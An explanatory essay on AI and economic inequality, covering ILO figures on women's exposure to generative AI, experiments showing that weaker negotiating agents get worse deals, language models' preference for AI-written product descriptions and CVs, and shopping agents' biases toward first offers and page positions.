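Women do more of the work that AI could take over. The International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, found in March 2026 that women were more exposed to generative AI than men in 88 per cent of the countries it analysed, according to Manila Bulletin's *ILO* (2026). In several of those countries, including the Philippines, more than 40 per cent of women's jobs were exposed.

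The first two rows of this table come from the same research, reported by the ILO and in Diversity UK's *Women face greater risks from generative AI, warns ILO report*. The third comes from an earlier ILO study covered by Fortune (2025).

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Share of occupations dominated by each sex that are exposed | 29% | 16% |
| Share of those occupations in the most exposed categories | 16% | 3% |
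| Share of each sex's jobs at the highest risk, high-income countries | 9.6% | 3.5% |

The first two rows count occupations, so an occupation with a million workers counts the same as one with a thousand. According to People Matters, 82 of the 436 occupations the ILO examined are female-dominated, so 29 per cent of those 82 is about 24 occupations. The third row counts jobs, which makes it a better guide to how many people AI could affect. Much of the gap comes from clerical work, which is highly exposed and employs many women.

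Exposure is also higher in rich countries. According to ILO figures reported by UN News (2025), 34 per cent of jobs are exposed in high-income countries and 11 per cent in low-income ones.

In the United States, exposure is highest in well-paid office jobs that require a college education. Many people in these jobs could cope fairly well with losing them, according to *Measuring US workers’ capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026). The paper scores occupations on workers' savings and age, how easily their skills transfer to other jobs, and the population density of the areas where they live. Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter, 26.5 million work in occupations that score above the median. But 6.1 million work in occupations that score in the lowest quarter, and about 86 per cent of them are women. They include many office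 clerks, secretaries and receptionists, especially in college towns and small state capitals.

The figure of 6.1 million depends on how the researchers calculate it. The working paper behind the article, Manning and Aguirre's *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (2026), also gives 6.1 million, but their book-chapter version gives 3.3 million. The scores are also based mostly on studies of local layoffs. After such a layoff, a secretary can look for work as a receptionist, but that won't help her if agents take over both jobs at once.

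### Why exposure can mean a gain or a loss

Of two workers with the same high exposure score, one may gain and the other lose, depending largely on who benefits from the time AI saves. Suppose an agent halves the time it takes to do a set of accounts. A self-employed bookkeeper can take on more clients or go home early, at least until competitors cut their fees. A payroll clerk's employer gets the saved time and may decide it needs one clerk instead of two.

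In a country where 11 per cent of jobs are exposed to AI, few people can lose their work directly to it, but few can use it to earn more. Exposure figures also don't show who has already lost out. The clearest loss so far is the hiring shortfall in exposed American occupations, which is a gap between age groups, and the ILO's figures don't show whether women have lost more jobs than men.

### Who has an agent

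Nobody has published good figures on who uses agents by country, income or sex. The closest are Stein's download data, which put about half of all use in the United States but don't cover income or sex.

People who are exposed to agents don't necessarily have access to one. For example, an insurance company may use agents to settle claims in a town where hardly any claimants have their own. People who do have agents may have ones of very different quality, since AI companies usually charge more for their stronger models.

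### When a weaker agent does the bargaining

Two experiments suggest that people with weaker agents get worse deals. In the first, *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), nine language models haggled over electronics, vehicles and property. The buyer's and seller's agents both knew the retail price. The buyer's also had a budget, and the seller's had an estimate of the wholesale cost.

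The researchers treated DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model, and GPT-3.5 and two small Qwen models as the weak ones, to measure the disadvantage of having a weaker agent.

| Buyer's agent | Seller's agent | Price compared with two strong agents |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Strong | 1.1 to 2.1% higher |
| Strong | Weak | 6.9 to 14.1% lower |

Sellers therefore lost more than buyers, about 9.5 per cent of the price on average. Their profit would fall by a much larger percentage. For example, if a dealer bought a car for $20,000 and sold it for 9.5 per cent less than the usual $23,000, the profit would fall from $3,000 to about $800.

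These figures cover only the 39 negotiations that every pair of models completed. The average price was about $1.4 million, so the figures mostly reflect how the models haggled over property.

The weaker models also went over their users' budgets more often. GPT-3.5 did so about 6 per cent of the time and the smaller Qwen model about 12 per cent, compared with 3 per cent or less for the stronger models. No model overspent when the budget was at or above the retail price, so only users with less to spend ended up with purchases they couldn't afford.

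Some agents with large budgets revealed them to the seller and then paid more than the list price. On average, agents with small budgets got larger discounts, by up to almost 9 percentage points. Part of that difference is automatic, since a buyer who can't afford the list price needs a discount to make any deal.

The second experiment, Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), involved real people and their belongings. Sixty-nine of the company's staff told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, and each got a $100 budget. Their agents then traded with no human involvement. The company ran four versions of the market at once. In two of them, everyone had the stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each person had a 50 per cent chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead.

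For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. Both differences are statistically significant (p = 0.03 and 0.015) and large for a market where the average price was about $20. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65 and Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. Opus users also completed about two more deals each than Haiku users. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference.

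A buyer with a weak agent paid about 12 per cent more in this market, far more than the 2 per cent Zhu and colleagues found. One likely reason is that a used bike has no list price, which leaves more to negotiate.

Staff represented by Haiku didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, staff rated deals by Opus at 4.05 and deals by Haiku at 4.06. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 17 preferred what Opus got them and 11 preferred what Haiku got them. That difference could easily be chance, though a group this small could also hide a real preference. A seller who gets $38 for a broken bike has no obvious reason to suspect that another agent would have got $65.

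### What a small loss adds up to

A hypothetical household uses an agent to haggle for and buy four second-hand items a week at about $20 each, or 208 items a year. If a weaker agent pays $2.45 more per item, the price gap in Project Deal, the household spends about $510 more a year.

Suppose a stronger agent costs an extra $20 a month, or $240 a year. It pays for itself after 98 purchases, so a household that buys more than that in a year should upgrade, although it then spends $240 just to avoid a disadvantage. A household that buys one item a week would lose only about $127 a year with the weaker agent, so it would be better off keeping that agent and accepting the yearly loss.

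If the loss were 2 per cent of the price, as for Zhu and colleagues' buyers, the first household would lose only $83. It would have to spend $12,000 a year through its agent for the upgrade to pay for itself. At either rate of loss, a fixed fee is a better bargain for people who spend more, so richer households would be more likely to have the better agent. Most shops don't haggle, though, so for now these losses would apply to only a small part of most people's spending.

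### Why it may pay to write with AI

People may also need AI to make a good impression on other people's AI. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) gave language models two descriptions of the same product, scientific paper or film, one written by a person and one by a model. The models had to choose one to buy or recommend. These are the results when GPT-4 wrote the AI version.

| | Models chose the AI version | People chose the AI version |
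|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% |
| Scientific papers | 78% | 61% |
| Films | 70% | 58% |

The comparison with people matters because the AI-written version might have been better. But only 13 research assistants made the human choices, so the second column is a rough estimate. Laurito and colleagues warn of a "gate tax", the price people would have to pay for AI writing help to avoid being overlooked by other people's AI.

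A seller probably wouldn't need the same AI as the buyer to benefit. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that models chose their own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than their general preference for AI text would predict. This difference could be due to chance, and the data would probably have revealed any difference above about 3.4 points. But models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 89 per cent of the time and GPT-3.5's only 66 per cent, so someone with a cheaper model might benefit less.

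The same preference could affect who gets an interview. For *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) took 2,245 CVs that people wrote before language models became common, and had several models rewrite the opening summary. Each model then chose between its own version and the original. After adjusting for quality, the larger models had a bias of 67 to 82 per cent, measured as the difference between the chances of choosing each version. At 82 per cent, a model picks its own version 91 times out of 100.

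In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants whose summaries were written by the employer's model were 23 to 60 per cent more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified people who wrote their own. The gap was largest in fields such as sales and accounting. Results were mixed when models compared their own summaries with those of other models. GPT-4o chose DeepSeek's summaries over its own, which fits Żatuchin's finding that models mostly share the same preferences.

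Xu and colleagues tried two remedies. Telling GPT-4o to ignore who wrote the summary cut its bias from 82 to 61 per cent. Letting it vote with two small models cut the bias to 30 per cent, but much of that drop may not reflect better judgement of the applicants. If the two small models had voted at random, the bias would still have fallen to 41 per cent.

Unlike the racial gaps in the pymetrics data, this bias depends on whether applicants write with AI. It would still hurt older or poorer applicants if they were less likely to do so. It could also help some disadvantaged people. An applicant who writes poor English can use a chatbot to produce the kind of summary the models favor, and the result may contain fewer clues to her nationality or class.

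### Fast replies and good positions

Shopping agents can disadvantage small businesses for reasons unrelated to what they sell. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which customers' agents looked for restaurants and building contractors, and the businesses' agents made offers. When three identical businesses made offers, the customers' agents chose the first offer 60 to 100 per cent of the time. Bansal and colleagues put the typical advantage of replying first at 10 to 30 times. A roofer who answers messages after work could therefore lose to a firm whose agent replies within a second, even if the roofer would have charged less.

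Customers can lose too, because an agent that accepts the first offer may miss a better one. When agents had 100 search results instead of three, the value they got for customers fell by 4 per cent with GPT-4o and 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. But when the search returned only the three best matches, some models came very close to the best possible result. A well-designed market could therefore give people much of the benefit of having an expert shop for them.

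Where a product appears on a page also affects whether an agent picks it. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) had agents choose from eight products in a mock online shop. Claude Sonnet 4 was about five times as likely to pick a product when it was near the middle of the top row as when it was in the bottom right corner. GPT-4.1 strongly favoured the left-hand column, while Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to pick products on the right. Telling the agents to ignore position didn't reduce these preferences much.

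Bansal and colleagues found that search order had almost no effect on leading models. Their result may differ from Allouah and colleagues' because Bansal's agents could contact businesses before deciding, while Allouah's had to choose directly from the page.

The mock shop also showed how sellers could benefit from having their own AI. When a model rewrote one product's description to appeal to shopping agents, the product's market share rose by 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points on average. Most rewrites made no significant difference, but a few raised the share by more than 15 points. The agents also sometimes missed small savings. When one of several otherwise identical products had a small discount, GPT-4.1 failed to choose it about 9 per cent of the time.

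Human shoppers also favour products at the top of a page, so agents may not make position bias worse overall. But people differ in where they look, while a popular model could favour the same positions for millions of customers. An update can also suddenly change which positions a model favours, as when one new version of Gemini switched from the bottom row to the top.

### Where AI narrows the gap

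The strongest opposing evidence comes from customer support. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), which Xu and colleagues cite, Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 support workers as their company introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. With it, workers resolved about 15 per cent more problems per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled workers gained most, while the best workers became only slightly faster and the quality of their work fell a little.

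AI writing help has also benefited real job seekers. Emma Wiles, Zanele Munyikwa and John Horton ran an experiment with almost half a million people on an online job market, and those who got AI help with their CVs were 8 per cent more likely to be hired. Some of them may have been hired in place of other applicants, so the gain might shrink if everyone had the same help.

Neither study involved people with unequal agents. The support workers who had AI all used the same assistant, and their employer wanted them to do well. But when a customer's agent bargains with a company's agent, the company profits if the customer's agent does badly.

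For many poorer people, though, the alternative to a weak agent is no help. A tenant owed a $600 deposit can't sensibly pay a lawyer $300 an hour to recover it, so even a mediocre agent could leave her better off. There is little direct evidence on how often this works. In a field experiment with small businesses in Kenya, Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave some owners an AI mentor based on GPT-4, a service few of them could otherwise have afforded. On average, the mentor made no difference to business performance, but owners who were already doing well gained, while those who were struggling did worse.

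Researchers have therefore measured the benefits to less skilled workers and job seekers in real use, while the evidence of losses from having a weaker agent comes from experiments, including Project Deal. Staff in Project Deal exchanged goods only on the terms of one market, in which everyone had Opus, so nobody actually had to sell a bike for $38.
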